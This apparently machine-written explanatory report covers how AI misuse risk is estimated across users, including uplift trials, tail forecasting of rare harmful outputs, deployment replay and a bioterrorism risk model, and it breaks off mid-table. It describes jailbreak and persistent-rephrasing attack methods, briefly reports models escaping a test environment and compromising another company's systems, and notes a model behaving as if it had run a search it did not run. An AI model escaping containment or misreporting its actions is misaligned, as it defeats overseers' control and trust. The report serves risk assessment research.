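# Estimating the misuse of AI models across populations of users and agents

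## What a population-level estimate adds to a test of one model

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by writing fraudulent emails or planning a biological attack. Companies that build large AI models and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models for this risk before release. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, either alone or when used by one tester. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the three usual methods: automated question sets, red-teaming (experts try to get harmful help from the model), and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not.

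A population-level estimate is a prediction of how many people or software agents will misuse a system, how often, and with what total harm. Tests of one model do not count users, and a good score cannot replace this estimate because misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). They also depend on the motives and resources of malicious actors, and on society's defences.

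Two more terms, baseline and uplift, connect the test to the estimate. The baseline is the level of risk or ability without the AI system in question, but with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software still available. Uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than with those other tools. Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK institute uses it for bad actors' use of AI for harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses it, means changes in performance from one model version to the next.

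### Four factors

The simplest population-level estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

or, in symbols, H = N × a × p × h. The formula holds by arithmetic. Attempts per actor means total attempts divided by actors, the chance of success means successes divided by attempts, harm per success means total harm divided by successes, and everything cancels except total harm. So the only room for disagreement is over the four values, and a capability evaluation bears mainly on p.

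Two hypothetical models, A and B, score the same on a test of how much they help with fraud. The company behind model A sells accounts and checks each customer's identity. Anyone can download model B and run it at almost no cost.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 50% | 50% |
| Actors per year (N) | 200 | 5,000 |
| Attempts per actor (a) | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 2% | 2% |
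| Harm per success (h) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected yearly harm (H) | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |

The success rate is far below the test score because a fraud also needs a victim and a way to collect the money. The hundredfold gap comes from access and price, because 25 times as many willing people get hold of model B and each tries four times as often.

Both totals include harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose that without either model, the same 200 people would have made five attempts each and succeeded 1% of the time, causing $10,000 of harm a year. Model A then adds $10,000 and model B adds $1,990,000, so the ratio between them rises to 199. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this added harm marginal risk, and its guidelines cover only that.

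Multiplying population averages can greatly underestimate harm when the actors most likely to succeed also do the most damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares a harmful outcome to a gate that actors reach by ladder. Each actor already has part of the ladder, in the form of money, expertise, materials or staff, and the model adds some rungs. The same help may leave a novice far short of the outcome but be enough for a well-equipped laboratory. Suppose 100 actors make one attempt each. Ninety are novices who succeed 1% of the time and do $100 of harm when they succeed, and ten are experts who succeed half the time and do $10,000. Expected harm is $50,090, nearly all of it from the experts. Multiplying the number of actors by their average chance of success (5.9%) and average harm ($1,090) gives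 about $6,400, roughly an eighth of the true figure. Calculating N × a × p × h for each group separately and adding the results avoids this error.

A population-level estimate requires knowing which group a test result applies to, and developers often don't say. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify in advance the assumed adversary's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

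### What a cyber benchmark leaves out

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues against treating computer security test scores as measures of risk. It starts from the standard division of risk assessment into hazard identification, frequency analysis and consequence analysis. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard. The model's score helps estimate frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works, but it doesn't measure consequences.

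To estimate the rest of the frequency, they ask whether the tool cuts an attacker's costs, lets one attacker reach many targets at once, requires little skill, and gets past existing defences. For consequence, they ask which actors would want the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who could not before. Most of these questions concern N, a and h, and the answers can change while a benchmark score stays the same. They cite a 2024 analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI systems did tasks that both people and AI systems can do for about one-thirtieth of the cost of human labour. A price drop that large could be enough on its own to multiply the number of attempts.

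Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with small technical steps taken from a catalogue of real attackers' techniques. They worded the requests neutrally, as a working attacker might when using a chat assistant. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the openly malicious prompts in HarmBench, an existing test set. Despite the high compliance with their own requests, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill and did not allow a large increase in scale.

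Lukošiūtė and Swanda's historical evidence is about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit body, recorded a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. If losing free domains mattered that much, writing the messages was probably never what limited phishing. This evidence is suggestive at best, because counts of reported attacks can't be used to tell how many attackers used a model or whether each message fooled more people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also concede that slow adoption would produce the same flat figures at first.

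The word "moderate" is also a judgement, not based on a count of attackers or a total of losses, and it applies to the chat assistants of 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automating the later stages of an attack would change the assessment. By July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI was disclosing that models under internal evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The assessment is therefore dated, but the point about what a benchmark omits still holds. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) makes the same point about fraud, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats capability scores as an imperfect proxy for risk and builds full numerical models of the missing factors.

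### Measuring the person instead of the output

A test can be brought closer to p by measuring what people manage to do with the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a standard safety measure called harmful capability uplift. The metric is a ratio, U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it). A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means people perform five times as well with the model. If people score zero without the model and succeed with it, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

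Vaccaro and colleagues' design requires three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone group shows whether the people using the AI contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. Because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, the participants work on a harmless proxy task, and Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Their example threshold, an R² above 0.25, could still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

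The existing studies provide limited evidence. In the paper's review, an Anthropic trial on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons gave U = 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. That result was statistically significant, but Anthropic did not publish the sample size. An OpenAI study with 100 participants gave U = 1.15, and an exercise in which 15 teams planned a biological attack gave U = 0.94. Neither result was statistically significant. Other trials had eight or ten people per group.

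This is closer to a population-level estimate than a benchmark is, because the measurement includes the baseline, but it covers only one of the four factors. The ratio also omits the absolute change in the success rate, which the estimate needs. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but the first adds four successes per thousand attempts and the second adds 400. Most of these studies also score written answers or plans, and doubling the score may not double the chance of success. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself.

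A trial's result also depends on who took part, and the volunteers are not a sample of the people who would attempt the crime being studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of participants, task and model version.

### Possible, useful, observed

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) places uplift within a broader inquiry into whether people will use system X for malicious purpose Y. It divides that question into plausibility (can X do Y at all?), performance (how well does X do Y?) and observed use (does anyone use X for Y in practice?).

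A 2023 exercise at MIT illustrates the first step, establishing plausibility. Students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. This drew attention from policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the students could have found as much through Google. Later studies that did measure uplift had less clear results. The next step, performance, covers this comparison with other tools, along with reliability, cost and ease of use. In one field experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the AI letters drew replies only a few percent less often. The experiment showed that a language model can imitate constituents convincingly, but it didn't measure how many people intend to use one that way.

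A population-level estimate needs evidence of observed use, which Goldstein and Sastry break down into application, actor and frequency. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring of their own users, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. It regularly contradicts expectations. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that materialised was criminals using encryption to hide. Observed use is the only one of the three stages that provides direct evidence on N and a. But most of this evidence arrives after release, and misusers who escape notice may differ systematically from those who get caught. Goldstein and Sastry deal mainly with human users and say little about software agents.

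### Requests, people and events

Much confusion in this area comes from mixing three units. Refusal rates describe requests, uplift describes people, and harm comes from events such as a completed theft or a poisoning, and there is no fixed ratio for converting one into another.

Suppose a company finds 10,000 malicious requests in a month. They could have come from one person with a script, from 10,000 curious people who each typed one and went no further, or from 50 groups that each sent 200 in the course of a single planned fraud. If 2% of those frauds succeed, the 10,000 requests lead on average to one harmful event. Goldstein and Sastry similarly contrast a terrorist who asks a model about chemical weapons once with dozens of groups that ask routinely.

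*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* points out that a refusal of one fixed prompt gives incomplete information about how people use a model in practice, since they can rephrase. If a model refuses 90% of requests and each rewording is an independent try, a person who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, so only 12% of people that persistent would be refused every time. It may be unclear which requests to count, because the neutral questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote could also come from a system administrator.

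The whole formula must use the same definition of an attempt. A fraudster may ask a model for one email and send it to 100,000 addresses. If an attempt is a campaign, a is 1 and p may be high; if it is a single email, a is 100,000 and p is tiny. Either definition works, but combining a from one with p from the other makes the result wrong by several orders of magnitude. Agents raise a similar problem for N. One person may run a thousand of them, so the analyst must decide whether the actor is the operator or the agent.

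### What a test of one model can settle

The four factors multiply, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. If a misuse depends on a step that the model cannot perform, the number of people who want the model to perform it makes no difference. Showing that a model cannot perform such a step is the strongest use of an isolated test, and it requires no information about users.

It does require confidence that the failure is genuine. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. Testers can reduce this doubt by training the model on the harmful task. If it still fails, it is unlikely to succeed by default. This stricter test is the relevant one for models that anyone can download because, as Zhang notes, users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals and the developer cannot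 recall it. A finding of no uplift is also weaker than a finding of incapacity. A model that does a job no better than existing tools, but far more cheaply, leaves p unchanged and may still raise N and a.

Even when tests can't rule out a misuse, they are cheap and repeatable, so evaluators can use them to compare successive models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda see some merit in the objection that nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. That unpredictability makes broad testing useful as an early warning. Cheap tests can also raise false alarms, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that a danger suggested by an easy benchmark may disappear under more realistic conditions. This is a reason to use benchmarks as a first filter and reserve human trials for the models they flag. Benchmarks can also be falsely reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a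 medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Dangerous capabilities are becoming harder to rule out as models improve. Zhang cites a February 2026 statement in which Anthropic said that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also said that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be impossible with current methods. For such a model, the test leaves p somewhere above zero, and the size of the risk depends on how many such programmes exist and how far they would get without the model.

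## From a few thousand test prompts to billions of requests

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A developer who tries 1,000 test prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer. After release, 10 million requests would produce ten on average. Language models receive billions of requests a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

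A model can therefore pass every test and still fail many times in deployment. Zero failures in 1,000 independent tests is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million requests. To lower that limit to one in a million by testing alone, the developer would need to run about three million prompts without a failure and check every answer. The alternative is to get more information from each prompt than a pass or a fail.

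### Elicitation probabilities

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore bases its method on a prompt's elicitation probability, defined as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts that both got no harmful answers in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 50 and one in a billion.

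Low but non-zero probabilities of a harmful answer are common. Angell and colleagues asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, an automated judge found that 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 sampled answers per question, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on the single-answer test but reached only 64% after 10,000 answers, so the single-answer test alone would not have shown the difference between them.

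Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk for n requests after release, where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of those requests:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, max(p₁, …, pₙ). It approximates the strength of the best jailbreak that anyone will find.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. It counts prompts that work routinely.
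- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if each request gets one reply: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 10,000 people each send a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt elicits the behaviour, is 63%. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably elicit the behaviour would miss this risk.

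### Extending the tail

All three measures depend mostly on the few most dangerous prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts shows directly how dangerous the top 1% and the top 0.1% are. For a release with 100,000 requests, the developer needs to know how dangerous the top 0.001% are, but the test set contains no such prompt.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

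ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, probabilities of one in a million, 1% and 50% become scores of about −2.6, −1.5 and 0.4. The conversion keeps the prompts in the same order, and every score converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%, so an extrapolation can't produce a probability of 130%.

The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima. Averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what the quantities are. Something similar holds for maxima: under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, each fixed step up in score cuts the share of prompts above that score by the same factor. The logarithm of the share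 is then a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts scoring above ψ, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the top prompt among n, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

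Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line with a = −4.6 and b = −13.8. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.5 to the top score.

| Number of prompts | Top score | Elicitation probability of the top prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |

No prompt in the test worked more than about once in 90 tries, but the forecast for 100,000 requests includes one that works about once in five. That forecast is uncertain because the line behind it is fitted to only ten points. If the score rose by 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 with each tenfold increase from 1,000 prompts, the forecast would be 13% or 26%.

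The choice of the Gumbel shape is also partly a guess. Jones and colleagues base it on an analogy with language models' prediction errors, which shrink in a regular way as training grows, because they see drawing more prompts as a kind of optimisation. A straight line would eventually overestimate the risk if the scores had a hard ceiling, and would underestimate it if their tail were heavier than a Gumbel's. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that this same method forecasts their tail risk more accurately, though the failures need not become rarer.

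### The misuse experiment

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the information. Jones and colleagues threw out prompts that already contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker would not yet know it. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to answer with one specific incriminating sentence.

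The forecasts of worst-query risk used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve (a log-normal model of −log p) to all the test-set scores, so ordinary prompts influenced the forecast as much as dangerous ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

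| | Ten-point tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test prompts, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Overall, 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, and 86% did when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The other 28% of all the worst-query forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average to bring the average error up to 1.7. Most of these misses concern very small probabilities (the average absolute error was below 0.02), so they matter less for one prompt than for a total over millions.

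The share of underestimates matters more for safety, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The tail fit underestimated about a third of the time. Its average error fell by 0.68 when the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, while the baseline barely improved. The two methods were about equally bad when forecasting from only 100 prompts to 10,000.

The behaviour-frequency forecasts used an easier target, the probability of a single key word given the words before it. They predicted how often prompts would cross thresholds that too few test prompts had crossed to estimate the frequency directly. The baseline was wrong by factors of 2,000 to 11,000, because a moderate underestimate of the tail produces an enormous underestimate of how many prompts lie beyond a threshold.

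These experiments extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over because the extra distance looks small on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but the experiments don't show that the line stays straight beyond 100,000 prompts, and checking would require the large test sets that the method is meant to replace.

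### Replaying real conversations

The models in that experiment date from 2024. More recent work at OpenAI predicts the behaviour of newer models from real prompts, with hardly any extrapolation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The team takes de-identified conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast, and after release the same graders measure the actual rate.

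Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final predictions after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Three of the 20 categories come close to misuse as defined here. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
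|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with requests about violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Complying with requests about non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Praise, propaganda or help for extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The exact forecast for violent wrongdoing was partly luck. In a retrospective test on the previous release, the same method forecast that the rate would fall to 6.2 per 100,000, but it rose to 24.9. Across all categories and releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a harmless-sounding fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search.

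Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the previous model's rate is hard to improve on when little changes. In 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was.

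The simulation also did better than a conventional test set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. For categories of forbidden content that moved by at least that much across the releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The formal test of this comparison gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in their inputs after seeing the outcomes. On this evidence, the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

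Outsiders can do a less accurate version of this with public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That loss of accuracy is small given that the method no longer depends on the developer's private records, at least for chat. OpenAI has since used simulation for agents as well. It reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The simulation compared the two models on employees' work, so it does not estimate how often outsiders will misuse either.

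Replay can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which would make replay more like the tail methods. So far, the tail methods can estimate rarer failures than replay can, but they rely on machine-generated prompts, which are less realistic.

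### Different users, persistent attackers

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues give some evidence on how much this assumption matters for ordinary traffic. They compared replays based on the old model's conversations with replays based on the new model's, and found that technical differences between the simulation and the real product contributed more to the largest errors than the shift in what users asked. Without the technical differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

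That is reassuring about most users over a few months but less so about criminals, because the replayed conversations exclude business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and everyone who refuses to let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a crime has good reason to be in one of those groups.

Small differences in wording can also matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions. For the model Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobia had an elicitation probability of about one in a million as originally worded and 19% in its most effective paraphrase. If a test set has one typical phrasing of a question and real users have thousands, the forecast may be based on the wrong probabilities. Angell and colleagues show that estimates from 30% of these prompts predict the worst cases in the other 70%. But they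 split the prompts at random, so paraphrases of the same question could appear in both groups, and the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about the same issue. It estimates the probability of extreme behaviours, such as enormously long answers, under a prompt distribution constructed mathematically from a second language model. The probabilities changed substantially when the researchers changed the second model. They present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The same warning arguably applies to the misuse experiment, where all 100,000 prompts per substance came from one model following one set of instructions. If real attackers use a trick that this model never produces,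 extrapolating further from its prompts will not reveal it.

Attackers also learn from refusals and change their prompts, but Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not. Repeated tries are easier to model than this adaptation. The earlier calculation, in which 20 tries against a 90% refusal rate gave an 88% chance of success, assumed that every request had the same chance of working on each try. If instead one request in ten always worked and the others never did, the refusal rate would still be 90%, but only 10% of requests would succeed within 20 tries. The success rate over many tries therefore depends on how the chances vary between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates that variation from a small number of samples by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for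 quantities between 0 and 1. Under this curve, the share of requests that still have not worked after N tries shrinks roughly as N to the power −α, where α is one of the two fitted parameters. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 cuts that share to a tenth of its earlier value if α = 0.5, but only to about 40% if α = 0.2. One attack method can therefore do worse than another on a single try but better over thousands.

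An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal what to change, so later prompts come from a more dangerous distribution than earlier ones, and a forecast based on the earlier ones will probably be too low. Developers also adapt, by blocking prompts that work and closing accounts, which has the opposite effect. None of these methods models how attackers and developers respond to each other.

### What counts as a useful answer

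Most of the misuse forecasts concern the probability that a model produces one exact sentence. Computing this probability takes little compute because it requires only a single pass through the model and no sampling. But it is a poor proxy for the probability of a harmful answer, because it excludes the many answers that give the same information in a different word order. Angell and colleagues identify this handcrafted target as a limitation of the earlier work.

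Jones and colleagues tried a more realistic version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error in worst-query risk fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 powers of ten. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which the best prompt in the test worked less than half the time but the best one in deployment worked more than half the time. These results are much better than those for the exact sentence, but the forecasts only went up to 10,000 prompts and concerned probabilities large enough to measure by sampling.

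An answer can contain a key word and still be wrong, incomplete or useless to a beginner, so Angell and colleagues use an automated judge to assess the whole answer instead. They sample from a deliberately less safe variant of the model and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matches brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they have tried it only on small models without extended reasoning. The judge also makes mistakes. Human trials are needed to test whether a person could act on the answer.

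### Harmful answers and harmed people

Even with a perfect forecast of harmful answers, most of the work of estimating misuse across a population would remain. If GPT-5.4's rate of 15.9 per 100,000 for violent wrongdoing held over a billion replies, it would produce 159,000 harmful answers. If each user involved received ten of them, 1% of those users meant to act and 2% of those succeeded, there would be about three attacks. If each user instead received two and 5% meant to act, with the same success rate, there would be about 80. These estimates start from the same number of harmful answers but differ by a factor of about 25, far more than the forecasting errors that Williams and colleagues usually found.

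Some of those attacks would have happened without the model. Others might not be counted, because someone who extracts working instructions can post them online, where anyone can use them without asking the model. For that kind of harm, the worst-query risk matters more than the total, since a single success may be enough to cause it.

Aggregate risk is easy to misread because it is the chance of at least one harmful answer, which can't exceed 100%. If each request has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the aggregate risk is almost exactly 100% for both a million requests and a billion. The expected number of harmful answers, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, is 100 for a million requests and 100,000 for a billion.

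## From uplift in a trial to the number of people able and willing to attack

A harmful answer leads to an attack only if somebody can act on it and wants to. An uplift trial gives evidence about whether people can act on it. To estimate the number of attackers from the trial's success rates, an analyst also needs to know how many people resemble the volunteers, how many of those would want to attack, and what would stop them outside the laboratory. Righetti (2025) works through this calculation for the research organisation GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

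In the scenario, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, build and release a known virus, and the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people. The model excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests reading his estimates as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

### The six factors

Righetti's formula splits the four-factor product into finer steps:

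expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment, roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
- L is the share of them who could build the virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside such a laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
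- R is the share who, in a given year, would put at least a month of effort into trying.
- E is the chance that a release causes more than 10,000 deaths.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could pay. The evidence is best for A. For the PhDs, he starts with 2,600 American graduates a year, then multiplies by 16 effective year groups, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. The result is about 87,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

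The evidence for L is much weaker. In an earlier assessment, twelve experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices 0% to 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Righetti derives about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates from that survey, but settles on 20% and 1%.

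These averages include people who give up. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in one month, 32% would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. In the survey's median answers, a STEM graduate's chance of success is 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. On those figures, 63% of the successes come from the few who keep going for at least a year. A model that helped only these people would add few attackers. To raise the average much, a model would have to make success feasible for people who quit after three to six months.

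### A tenfold larger pool

In the AI scenario, a model crosses two thresholds. In a three-month randomised trial, it raises the share of STEM graduates who can build an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In another trial, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's point values, first for today and then for the AI scenario. The rows for people able to do the laboratory work and for able attackers are calculated by multiplication.

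| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 30,000 → 60,000 | 200,000 → 2.2 million | 200,000 → 2 million |
| Operational success (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Able attackers per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

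The number of people able to do the laboratory work rises from 430,000 to about 4.3 million, and PhDs make up less than 1% of the increase. Most of the newly able people have little training and, by assumption, little inclination to attack, so the number of able attackers rises only about sevenfold, from roughly one every 126 years to one every 18. Today, PhDs are 7% of the people able to do the work but about three-quarters of the able attackers, because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates. In the AI scenario, their share of the attackers falls to about a fifth.

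A trial of STEM graduates would supply only one of these changes, the rise from 1% to 11%. Multiplying by E, which Righetti puts at 20%, gives a 0.16% yearly chance of an epidemic today. The trial result alone would raise this to 0.47%. The rest of the increase, to 1.1%, comes from Righetti's assumptions that the model also doubles the PhDs' success rate, multiplies everyone else's by ten, and doubles intent in the two less trained groups because more people attempt something that looks achievable. He leaves O unchanged. Help with planning should raise it, but people who need a model for the laboratory work are probably less capable than those who don't, and he assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

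Anyone repeating these calculations may want to check the report's parameter chapter. The summary tables label O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the chapter uses it as the share who get through, as we do here. The chapter also gives the third group's laboratory success rate as 0.05% instead of 0.1%. Using the lower figure would cut the number of people able to attack today to 330,000 but hardly change the risk, since so few people in that group would try.

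### Medians from simulation

To get his published results, Righetti gives each factor a range instead of a single value, draws a random value from each range, multiplies the draws, and repeats this 100,000 times. The table shows the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, next to the median answers of eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters). The reviewers entered their own values and could then give answers that differed from the model's results.

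| | Righetti | Eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
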